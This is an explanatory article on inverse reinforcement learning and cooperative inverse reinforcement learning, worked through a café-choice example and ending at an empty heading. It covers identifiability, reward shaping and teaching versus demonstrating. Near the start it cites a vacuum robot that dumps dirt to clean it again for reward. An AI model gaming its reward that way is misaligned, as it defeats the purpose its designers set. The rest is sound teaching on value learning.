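# Learning human values by watching and by interacting: inverse reinforcement learning, cooperative value learning and their causal assumptions

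## What does it mean to infer an objective from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. It developed in machine learning, where engineers usually have to write down an objective before a machine can pursue it, and sometimes write down the wrong one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum-cleaning robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. A machine that could infer the objective from people's behaviour might avoid such mistakes. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse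 Reinforcement Learning*.

The setting has two parties. One is a person who has an objective, and the other is a machine that tries to learn it. (Many papers say "human" and "robot".)

### A person and two cafés

A person buys coffee each morning at one of two cafés, A and B. A state describes her situation, including where she is, what time it is and which cafés are open. An action is something she can do in that state, here walking to A or to B. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state after she acts. Walking to A usually ends at A's counter, but on some mornings it ends in a long queue. The reward function gives each state or action a number for how much she values it. Her policy is the rule that determines which café she goes to in each state, or the probability that she goes to each one.

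A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. If γ = 0.9 and each step is a day, a coffee tomorrow is worth nine tenths of one today, and a coffee in ten days about a third. The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted reward expected afterwards if the agent keeps to its policy. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

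Value and reward can differ. Suppose B offers a loyalty card with a free cup after ten visits. She may go to B on a morning when she would enjoy A's coffee more, because the visit brings the free cup closer. Her behaviour tracks value, and the machine has to infer reward from that. Without the card, today's choice has no effect on tomorrow, so the difference in value between the cafés equals the difference in reward. The arithmetic below uses the easier case, without the card.

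### The problem as Russell posed it

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, Russell (1998) posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising. The problem assumes we have measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's own body.

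Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell presented algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They set it in a Markov decision process and assumed the observed behaviour was optimal. Two of their three algorithms start from the agent's complete policy. The third starts from a finite set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), which they considered more realistic. They had in mind both teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

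*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem formally. Given a Markov decision process without its reward function and a set of demonstrations (recorded stretches of behaviour), the task is to find the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. This version leaves out the sensory measurements and assumes that the person and the machine both see which state the person is in.

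A machine could instead copy the actions, as imitation learning does. This requires only pairs of states and actions, with no assumption that the actions were good. The main argument for inferring rewards is that they can still apply when circumstances change. If A moves to the other side of the square, a copied policy still leads to the old door, but the knowledge that she likes A's coffee remains useful. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable without affecting the reward. Ng and Russell added that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. Rewards can also be hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), used the example of driving, where an expert can demonstrate trade-offs that a programmer would struggle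 to specify.

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The advantage over copying depends on finding the right reward function, but many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

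Learning a reward function is also different from adopting it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches a person in the morning and learns that she wants coffee. The robot should not start wanting coffee itself. In their proposal, its objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and what it learns about her helps it do that. A robot that adopted the café-goer's reward would queue at A to get itself a coffee, whereas one that served her would order ahead for her or warn her that A is shut.

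Adopting the inferred objective is sometimes harmless. Arora and Doshi describe experiments in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward function to train a remotely controlled helicopter. Presumably this works because the pilot's preferences concern how the helicopter flies, whoever is flying it. A person's preferences about their own breakfast do not transfer to a robot in the same way.

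### A choice rule and one update

People do not go to their favourite café every day. If the machine assumed that they did, a single visit to B would rule out any preference for A. The usual repair is a choice rule with some noise in it. A person is Boltzmann-rational if she chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a number β (beta), the rationality parameter. With two cafés worth V(A) and V(B), the rule is:

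P(A) = exp(β·V(A)) / [exp(β·V(A)) + exp(β·V(B))]

With more options, the denominator gains a term for each. Dividing top and bottom by the numerator shows that only the gap between the values matters:

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β·(V(A) − V(B)))]

If β = 1 and A is better by 1, she goes to A with probability 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73. At β = 0 she chooses either option with equal probability. At β = 5 she goes to A 99 mornings in 100, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she goes to A approaches 1.

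This formula can be derived in two ways. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it for a person who settles for good enough, so that her choices fall short of the best by a set amount on average. The Boltzmann rule is the most random of all the choice rules with that property, so it makes the fewest further assumptions. Economists instead suppose that she always picks the best option but has passing reasons that the observer cannot see, such as an errand next door to B. Rawat and Rust show that if those reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, her choices appear to the observer to follow exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. A visit to B may therefore be a mistake or a good decision made for a hidden reason. A machine that steered her back to A would help her in the first case and get in her way in the second.

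Now let the machine watch. It considers two hypotheses, that she values A above B by 1 and that she values B above A by 1, and it gives each a probability of 0.5. She goes to A. That had probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened:

P(prefers A, after one visit) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

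If she goes to A again the next day, the same step gives:

P(prefers A, after two visits) = 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²) = 0.88

A third visit to A raises the probability to 0.95. Each visit to A multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and each visit to B divides them by the same amount, so after two visits to A and one to B, the machine assigns the same probability as it did after the first morning.

Ramachandran and Amir put IRL in this form in 2007, combining prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. The sum over reward functions is easy to compute when there are only two, but Jeon and colleagues note that it is often intractable for realistic sets. Programs therefore approximate it or find only the single reward function that makes the behaviour most likely.

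### What the update takes for granted

The figure of 0.88 describes her preference correctly only if her objective stays fixed, the machine has the right choice rule, it knows which options she had, she and the machine know the same things about the situation, and she is not acting for the machine's benefit.

Two visits can be combined as evidence only if both express the same preference. Someone new to the neighbourhood may try A on Monday and B on Tuesday to find out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film recommender whose user explores a range of genres before settling on thrillers. Most of the earlier work it reviews, including work that models people's mistakes, assumes that the person's policy stays the same. The objective itself may also change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for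 Assistance Games* (2026) allows a different preference in every round, provided the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, and proves that learning has fundamental limits without that condition.

The inference depends heavily on the choice rule. Suppose she mostly goes wherever her colleagues are going, so that β is 0.1. One visit to A should then move the machine's estimate from 0.5 to 0.525, and a machine that assumes β = 1 will be far too confident. The rule also treats each visit as independent of earlier ones. If she goes to A on Tuesday out of habit, because she went on Monday, the calculation wrongly counts the second visit as new evidence.

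The inference also depends on what options she had. If B was shut on Monday, she would have gone to A under either hypothesis, and the probability should stay at 0.5. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a general risk of learning from demonstrations, because the machine never observes everything the person could have done, and a wrong guess about those options can make the inference wrong.

She may also go to A because she wrongly thinks B is shut. Behaviour depends on both beliefs and rewards, so the machine has to assume something about one to infer the other. Economists commonly assume that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. They also cite a study that instead assumed the reward and inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. This was possible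 largely because the reward was safe to assume (1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it), whereas few objectives outside sport are that clear.

The update's remaining assumption is that she wants coffee and gives no thought to the machine observing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "demonstration by expert", in which the person does the task efficiently, as if she were alone. If she knows that the machine is learning, she may go to A three days running to make her preference clear. Those visits are stronger evidence of her preference than three casual ones, but the machine can use the extra evidence only if it recognises that she is trying to communicate.

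### Watching, teaching, asking and changing the situation

When a person can act with the machine in mind, she can teach it as well as be watched by it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that making a cup of coffee quickly while a robot looks on is an inefficient way to teach it to get coffee. She would do better to explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies are, and tell it what to do about a pot left too long on the hotplate. They designed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to allow for such teaching. It is a game in which the person and the machine are both rewarded according to her reward function, but only she knows what it is. Sometimes she only needs to say what she wants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that it is much easier to ask for coffee at eight every morning than to make it at eight for several days until the machine learns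 the pattern.

The machine can also ask a person to choose between A and B. Jeon and colleagues model the reply with the same two-option formula as the visits above, except that the machine has set the options itself and does not have to guess them. They extend this approach to evidence that people give without meaning to. For example, they treat switching a robot off as a choice between the robot stopping at that point and the robot carrying on. Even a pair of shoes lined up by the door is evidence, since somebody made the effort to put them that way.

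An observer can also change the situation. If A raises its price and she keeps going, the preference is worth at least the difference to her, and the price at which she switches measures the preference in money. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a version of this in which a machine acts for a person across a sequence of different tasks. Whenever it surprises her by doing worse than she would have, she demonstrates what she wanted, and the aim is to keep the number of surprises small.

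Watching places no burden on her. Arora and Doshi say part of IRL's appeal is that it can use data recorded during a task without anyone intervening in it. By contrast, asking her a question takes some of her time, and an experiment that keeps her out of A for a week deprives her of the coffee she prefers.

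## What can be learned by watching someone who acts well?

A machine can learn the most from watching when its data are unlimited, so suppose it can follow the café-goer indefinitely. Suppose also that it knows her discount factor, and that she either always takes the best action or follows the Boltzmann rule with a β that the machine knows. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that estimation is then the easy part for a Boltzmann-rational person. As long as she can get from any state to any other, the machine can count how often she takes each action in each state and where each action leads, and these frequencies converge to the true probabilities.

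Even if a machine knows a person's complete policy, it may not know her reward function. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would rule out every alternative, apart from differences that do not matter, such as a constant added everywhere. When rewards can depend on both the state and the action, behaviour in a single environment is never enough to identify the reward function.

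### Every reward that fits

Take the person who always acts optimally, and suppose for now that her rewards R(s) depend only on the state. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives an exact test for whether a candidate R could explain her policy. The derivation, which Oh sets out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, begins with the value of being in state s:

V(s) = R(s) + γ × (average of V over the states her action leads to)

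If she took some other action a once and then returned to her usual policy, she would get:

R(s) + γ × (average of V over the states that a leads to)

R(s) and γ are the same in both lines, so her policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, no other action leads on average to more valuable states than her action does.

V itself depends on R. To get a condition on R alone, write P* for the table of transition probabilities under her policy, P_a for the table under action a, and I for the identity matrix. Then V = R + γP*V, which gives V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R, and the test becomes:

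(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0, in every state and for every action a

A constant reward satisfies the inequality for any policy. If every state brings a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, every plan is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. All the averages are then 10, and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. Any behaviour could therefore be explained by supposing that the person doesn't care what happens.

The feasible reward set contains every reward function R that meets the conditions. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as all the objectives that the person may be optimising. Since the conditions are linear in R, any weighted average of two feasible rewards is also feasible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) removes differences of scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. The set is then a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces.

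Her policy is optimal under every reward function in this set, but *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out that the value of any other policy varies between them. If she goes to A every day, B may be almost as good or it may be terrible, so a machine that has only watched her can't tell whether B is a good second choice when A is shut.

### Potential shaping

Some of this ambiguity has a very regular form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy alone. One is to multiply all rewards by a positive number. Another, now known as potential shaping, starts by giving each state an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever she moves from state s to state s′, add Φ(s) to her reward and subtract γΦ(s′). (Some papers reverse both signs, which makes no difference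 because Φ is arbitrary.)

Along a trajectory from a starting state s₀, the first step adds Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁). The second adds Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂), which becomes γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) after discounting by γ. The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, as do the matching terms at every later step, so after T steps only Φ(s₀) − γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. The last term goes to zero as T grows, or is zero if the trajectory ends in a state with zero potential. Every trajectory from s₀ therefore gains exactly Φ(s₀), whatever she does along the way.

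Suppose café A is east of the café-goer's home and café B is west. She does not mind either walk, A's coffee is worth 2 to her and B's is worth 1, and the episode ends when she has drunk her coffee. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potential be 1 at home, −2 at A's counter, and 0 at B's counter and at the end.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk east to A | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0.9 × (−2) = 2.8 |
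| Drink A's coffee | 2 | 2 − 2 − 0 = 0 |
| Total for going to A | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 2.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 2.8 |
| Walk west to B | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Drink B's coffee | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Total for going to B | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |

Both totals rise by 1, which is the potential of home, so A stays ahead by 0.9. With either reward function, an optimal person goes to A, and a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 goes there on 71 mornings in 100. But the first reward function describes someone who likes A's coffee, while the second describes someone who prefers B's coffee and goes to A because she enjoys walking east.

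### What a noisy chooser reveals

A person who sometimes takes the worse option reveals more about her values than one who never does. If she always chooses A, the machine can infer only that A is at least as good as the alternative. If she chooses A 71 per cent of the time and β is known, it can calculate how much better A is. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that when she acts optimally, any feasible reward is a shaping term minus a penalty on the actions she never takes, and these penalties can be arbitrarily large. If her choices are noisy, she takes every action sometimes, so her behaviour determines the penalties but not the shaping term.

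The reason is visible in the choice rule. Write π(a|s) for the probability that she takes action a in state s. In the model that Cao and colleagues use, she also gets a small bonus for keeping her choices random, which on the economists' reading is the benefit of being able to act on whatever passing reasons come up later. Taking the logarithm of the rule and rearranging gives:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V over the states a leads to)

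The machine can observe the first term on the right. The other two have the form of potential shaping, with V as the potential. Cao and colleagues prove that any function of the state can replace V, and that each choice gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy. Two reward functions therefore lead to the same noisy behaviour in an environment if and only if they differ by shaping. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 100 remain undetermined.

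*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with an equivalent result from 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results from finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones.

The machine can learn more if it can assume that rewards depend only on the state. Each choice between two next states shows how their values compare, and enough overlapping comparisons can link all the states. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some single state can lead to either, depending on the action, and they also count states joined by a chain of such links. If actions have deterministic outcomes, or if there are enough different actions, a state-only reward can be identified up to a constant exactly when all states are linked.

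Suppose the café-goer always alternates between home and a café. Her behaviour then reveals how A compares with B, but not how either compares with home. One could add c to the reward for being at home and subtract c/γ from the reward for being at either café, and she would act just the same, since she cannot have one without the other. If she can also stay at home for the morning, and sometimes does, her choices also reveal how the cafés compare with home, and the ambiguity disappears. This assumes that her reward depends only on where she is. If she minds the hill on the way to A, her reward also depends on her action, and a state-only model will wrongly attribute her dislike of the hill to the places themselves.

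### When the ambiguity matters

Shaping is harmless in the environment where the machine watched her, because it shifts the value of all plans from the same starting point equally and so leaves their whole ranking unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that the main use of a learned reward is to compute an optimal policy, and shaping never interferes with that. The constant reward also fits an optimal person's behaviour, but a machine that planned with it could do anything.

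Now the two cafés swap premises. The original reward function gives 1.8 for walking west to A's new address and 0.9 for walking east, so she should go west. The shaped reward function gives 2.8 + 0.9 = 3.7 for walking east and 1 for walking west. A machine that had inferred the shaped function would send her to A's old address, which is the mistake that inferring rewards was supposed to avoid.

This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's result, which holds in every environment. Their shaping term depends on where each step ends, so it would change along with the street and still cancel. The machine instead infers from behaviour a number for "walk east from home", and that number is based on the old destination.

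Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model fitted to the old rules may fail to predict the effects of a new policy. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely varied it much. The researchers estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate lower ones. They found that cutting the car tax and raising the petrol tax could make most citizens better off while increasing revenue and reducing emissions. Some shaped versions of the estimated preferences would explain behaviour under a single tax regime equally well, so part of this forecast presumably comes from the form that the researchers assumed preferences take.

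### How the standard methods choose

A program that has to return one reward function needs a further rule to choose it. Maximum-margin methods pick the one that makes the person's choices look most clear-cut. In Ng and Russell's version, the program adds up, over all states, the gap between the action the person takes and the next best one, and picks the feasible reward with the largest total. This rules out the constant reward, whose gaps are all zero. The program also caps the size of any reward and applies a penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours functions that are non-zero in only a few states.

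This assumes that people's options differ greatly in value to them and that they care about few things. A café-goer who only slightly prefers A would appear to prefer it strongly, and a machine relying on that estimate might keep her in a long queue at A when she would rather go to B.

Abbeel and Ng avoid the problem by trying only to match the expert's performance. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, with unknown weights. If the machine finds a policy that accumulates the same expected amount of every feature as the expert, it earns the same expected reward whatever the weights are. Their algorithm is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the expert even if it never recovers the expert's reward function. This is enough if the machine will do the same task in the same environment.

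Maximum-entropy methods start with the probability distributions over trajectories that match the observed feature totals, and choose the most random one. When each action has only one possible outcome, this makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The methods then find the reward weights that make the recorded trajectories most likely. Cao and colleagues argue that many of these methods implicitly treat the person as myopic, because they make each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This is equivalent to setting V to the same constant in every state. In the café example, it would attribute the whole gap of 0.9 to the walk east and none of it to the coffee.

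In some settings this criticism seems too strong. A decomposition in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's paper implies that when each action has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting, a person who plans ahead but chooses noisily also produces each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. But if the method models the person as planning ahead, the shaped rewards all fit equally well, and maximum entropy no longer selects among them. The choice then depends on which features the engineers allowed.

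Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a later method, trains a classifier to distinguish the person's behaviour from the machine's and is designed to learn the reward and the shaping term separately. Kang finds that this removes the shaping ambiguity only if the reward depends on the state alone, the same action in the same state always has the same outcome, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum.

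Bayesian methods, such as Ramachandran and Amir's, need not pick a single answer, but data cannot change the relative probability of two reward functions that predict the same behaviour. If the original and shaped rewards in the table each start with a probability of 0.5, they still have it after a thousand mornings, because both predict A on 71 mornings in 100. Only the prior can make one more probable than the other, for example through a belief that people care more about coffee than about compass directions. The advantage is that the machine still has both hypotheses when the cafés swap, and can detect that they imply different choices.

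Economists often set the reward of one action in each state in advance. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacement, whose cost the modeller already knows. Kang proves that fixing these rewards is enough to identify all the others, and calls it a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. This holds for behaviour in the original environment, but the fixed rewards must be true if the model is to predict behaviour in a changed one. If one sets the rewards for both coffees and the walk west to zero, the reward inferred from the data for walking east is 0.9, and the model predicts the wrong direction after the swap.

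### Watching in more than one environment

The swap can also remove the ambiguity it exposes. Let c be how much more she values A's coffee than B's, and w how much more she values walking east than west. With β = 1, the log-odds of her walking east (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) are w + 0.9c while A is in the east. She walks east on 71 mornings in 100, so the log-odds are 0.9. Both the original reward (w = 0, c = 1) and the shaped one (w = 1.8, c = −1) fit this value.

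After the swap, the log-odds are w − 0.9c. If she now walks east on only 29 mornings in 100, the log-odds are −0.9, and the two equations have a single solution, w = 0 and c = 1. The machine can find this solution without asking her anything or changing anything itself. If the shaped reward had been the true one, she would have walked east on 94 mornings in 100.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two environments that share a reward function but differ in their transition probabilities or discount factors. Each environment gives its own version of the formula for r(s, a), with its own unknown V. Setting the two equal gives a system of linear equations whose unknowns are the values of all the states in both environments. If the environments differ enough for these equations to determine the values up to a constant, the equations also determine the reward up to a constant.

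Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a checkable condition. It uses a matrix built by placing I − γ₁P₁ for the first environment beside I − γ₂P₂ for the second, for each action, and stacking the results. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that its rows give 2n − 1 independent equations. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as the condition requires. The condition also held in a 100-square grid where the environments differed only in how often a move went astray.

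An observer can sometimes infer the rewards by watching two people who share them but differ in patience. In the café example, the log-odds are w + γc, so a second person with the same tastes and a discount factor of 0.5 would provide the second equation needed to solve for w and c. Rolland and colleagues show that this works in general if the actions differ enough in where they lead. But the observer has to know both discount factors, and it is hard to see how they could learn them without already knowing the rewards.

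A deadline can also help an observer infer the reward. On the last morning before the café-goer moves away, B's loyalty card is worthless to her, so if she visits B, it is only for the coffee. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, prove that behaviour over a fixed period can identify the reward up to a constant. The reward must stay the same throughout, the observer must know what the final state is worth, and the café-goer's actions must give her sufficiently varied routes through all the states.

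Two people can meet the condition and still differ too little for c to be estimated accurately. If their discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, their log-odds would differ by only 0.01c. Even with 10,000 mornings of data on each person, the standard error on c would be about 3, too large to measure a difference of 1. A hundred mornings before the swap and a hundred after would reduce the standard error to about 0.17. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also make the rank test misleading, and they give a stricter version that allows for such errors.

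Some environments also reveal more about the reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same features in different layouts. Teaching in one grid recovers a reward that works in both, while teaching only in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

Watching a person in more environments will not reveal how much she values something her actions don't affect. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any state variable whose next value depends only on its present one, and they mention weather, customer demand and stock prices. The café-goer may love sunny mornings, but she cannot bring them about, so nothing she does depends on how much she loves them. This is harmless until someone gains control of the variable. If her landlord sets the heating, her choice of jumper shows how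 she copes with the cold but not how much she values being warmer, which is information a machine would need if it took over the thermostat.

A machine often does not need to identify a reward fully. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned in two environments is guaranteed to work in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent. The reward could never be fully identified, because the agent's actions do not affect the wind. But after four experts had acted under different wind patterns, further experts added no information, and the learned reward produced optimal behaviour under a new pattern. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two environments supplied only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to identify the reward, yet the learned reward still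 transferred to a third environment with much more volatile productivity. When the researchers specified which three quantities the firm's reward depended on, the program recovered the reward exactly.

These results can also be obtained from one person. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching someone whose circumstances change while her objective stays the same, an approach they think suits economics and finance especially well. But she must have adapted to each change. If the café-goer walks east for a week after the swap out of habit, the machine will infer that she likes the walk. This is one of many ways a wrong model of the person can mislead it. The machine also depends on a useful change happening, unless it can choose the conditions under which she acts, as in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

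## What does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assume instead?

The results so far concern a person who pays no attention to the machine. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) models the two as players in one game. Her actions can inform the machine as well as get things done, and the machine can act while it is still learning. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the work on CIRL, told Filan (2021) that it is the simplest case of an assistance game, in which a machine acts for a person whose goal it has to learn.

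### The elements of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game by the elements in the table below. The last column illustrates each element with a machine that can order ahead for the café-goer.

| Element | Meaning | In the café example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world, which both players see | Where she is, which cafés are open, any order already placed |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to the person and to the machine | She walks to A or B; it orders at A, at B or not at all |
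| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | How likely she is to meet a queue |
| Θ | The possible values of a reward parameter θ, which stays fixed and which only she sees | How much more she values A's coffee than B's |
| R | One reward function for both players, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | Her enjoyment of the coffee, less the wait |
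| P₀ | The probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which both players know | θ is 1 or −1 with equal probability |
| γ | The discount factor | As before |

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn from P₀, and the human learns θ. In every round, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's actions, and receive the same reward. The machine's policy can depend only on past states and actions, so the machine cannot infer θ from the rewards.

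The person and the machine share a reward, and a better-informed machine will earn more of it. This gives the person an incentive to teach and the machine an incentive to learn, even though the reward function has no terms for teaching or learning. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues also had a machine helping someone with a hidden goal, but the model treated that person as part of the environment, so she could not decide to teach.

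### Why the machine needs only its belief

Planning for two cooperating players who each know something the other doesn't is extremely hard in general, and exact methods can take doubly exponential time. In a CIRL game, only one player has private information, a single fact, θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a problem with one decision-maker.

An imagined coordinator who sees everything except θ can plan for both players. In each round the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule, such as "walk to A if θ is 1 and to B if θ is −1". The person, who alone knows θ, applies the rule. The coordinator sees what the person does and updates the probability of each θ by Bayes' rule. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent planning when part of the state is hidden. Each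 POMDP state combines a state of the world with a value of θ, so a game with 100 world states and 5 values of θ becomes a POMDP with 500 states. For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a matching plan that earns the same reward.

In a POMDP, the probabilities of the hidden states summarise everything in the history that matters for future decisions. Here the machine can see the state of the world but not θ, so the summary is its belief about θ. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and that belief, except that the person's policy also depends on θ. If θ has two possible values, the machine needs to remember only one probability, however long it has interacted with her.

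To get that probability right, though, the machine has to know which rule she is following. If her rule is to walk to A whatever θ is, her walking to A carries no information about θ. Ordinary IRL makes one particular assumption about her rule.

### Ordinary IRL as a best reply

A best reply is the policy that earns the most reward given the other player's policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the game into a learning phase, in which the human and the machine take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the machine acts alone, to find out which human policy IRL is a best reply to. Suppose that in the learning phase the human gives a demonstration by expert, meaning she takes whatever action brings the most immediate reward. The machine's best reply is to use IRL to work out the probability of each θ, and then to maximise expected reward. When the reward is linear in θ, the machine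 can act as if θ equalled its average under those probabilities.

So IRL is the right method when a person acts as if she were alone. But if she knows that the machine is using IRL, acting that way may not be her best response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to prove that in some games it isn't.

### Paperclips and staples

Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The machine initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. She moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The machine then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

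Acting alone, she would get 2(1 − θ) from two staples, 2θ from two paperclips and exactly 1 from one of each. She would therefore make two of whichever she prefers, and would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A machine that assumes she acts this way will respond as follows:

| She makes | Machine's estimate of θ | Machine makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | Below 0.5, on average 0.25 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
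| 1 of each | Exactly 0.5 | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| 2 paperclips | Above 0.5, on average 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Now suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, which is 0.02 less. If she makes two staples, the machine then makes 90 more, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each. The machine's estimate of θ will be slightly wrong, at exactly 0.5, but it will do what she wants.

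She does equally well either way when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those values, her best reply is to make one of each. If the machine learns that she has switched to this policy, its estimates change a little but its three responses stay the same, so neither player has a reason to change again.

Averaged over all values of θ, the expected total rises only slightly, from 69 to 69.27, because she changes her action for only 11 per cent of them. Giving the machine θ from the start would raise the average only to 69.28, so teaching recovers nearly all of what she loses when the machine lacks θ.

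### Expert and instructive demonstrations in simulation

The 2016 paper also tested the idea in a larger game, with a program playing the person. In the learning phase, the person steers a robot around a grid. In the deployment phase, the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward is a weighted sum of features, each strongest near one point on the grid, and the robot uses maximum-entropy IRL to learn the weights.

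Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared an expert demonstration with an instructive one. Computing the person's exact best reply would have taken too much computation, so they approximated it. Their program looked for a path with a high reward after subtracting a penalty for any difference between the path's feature totals and the average totals the machine would predict for someone with her θ. In their illustration, the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the machine learns little about anywhere else. The instructive path visits both good areas.

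"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested 500 randomly chosen sets of reward weights with 3 features and with 10. The experiment measured the machine's regret (the reward it lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights), the distance between the estimated and true rewards, and the difference between the behaviour each would produce. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures. Their advantage on the last two was larger with 3 features, which the paper takes as a sign that fewer weights are easier to teach.

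They also varied how rational the machine expected her to be. Her regret was lowest when it expected moderate noise in her actions. If it expects her to act at random, it learns nothing from what she does. If it expects perfection, many different weights predict the same path, so her path can't show the machine which of them is right.

### How much one action can reveal

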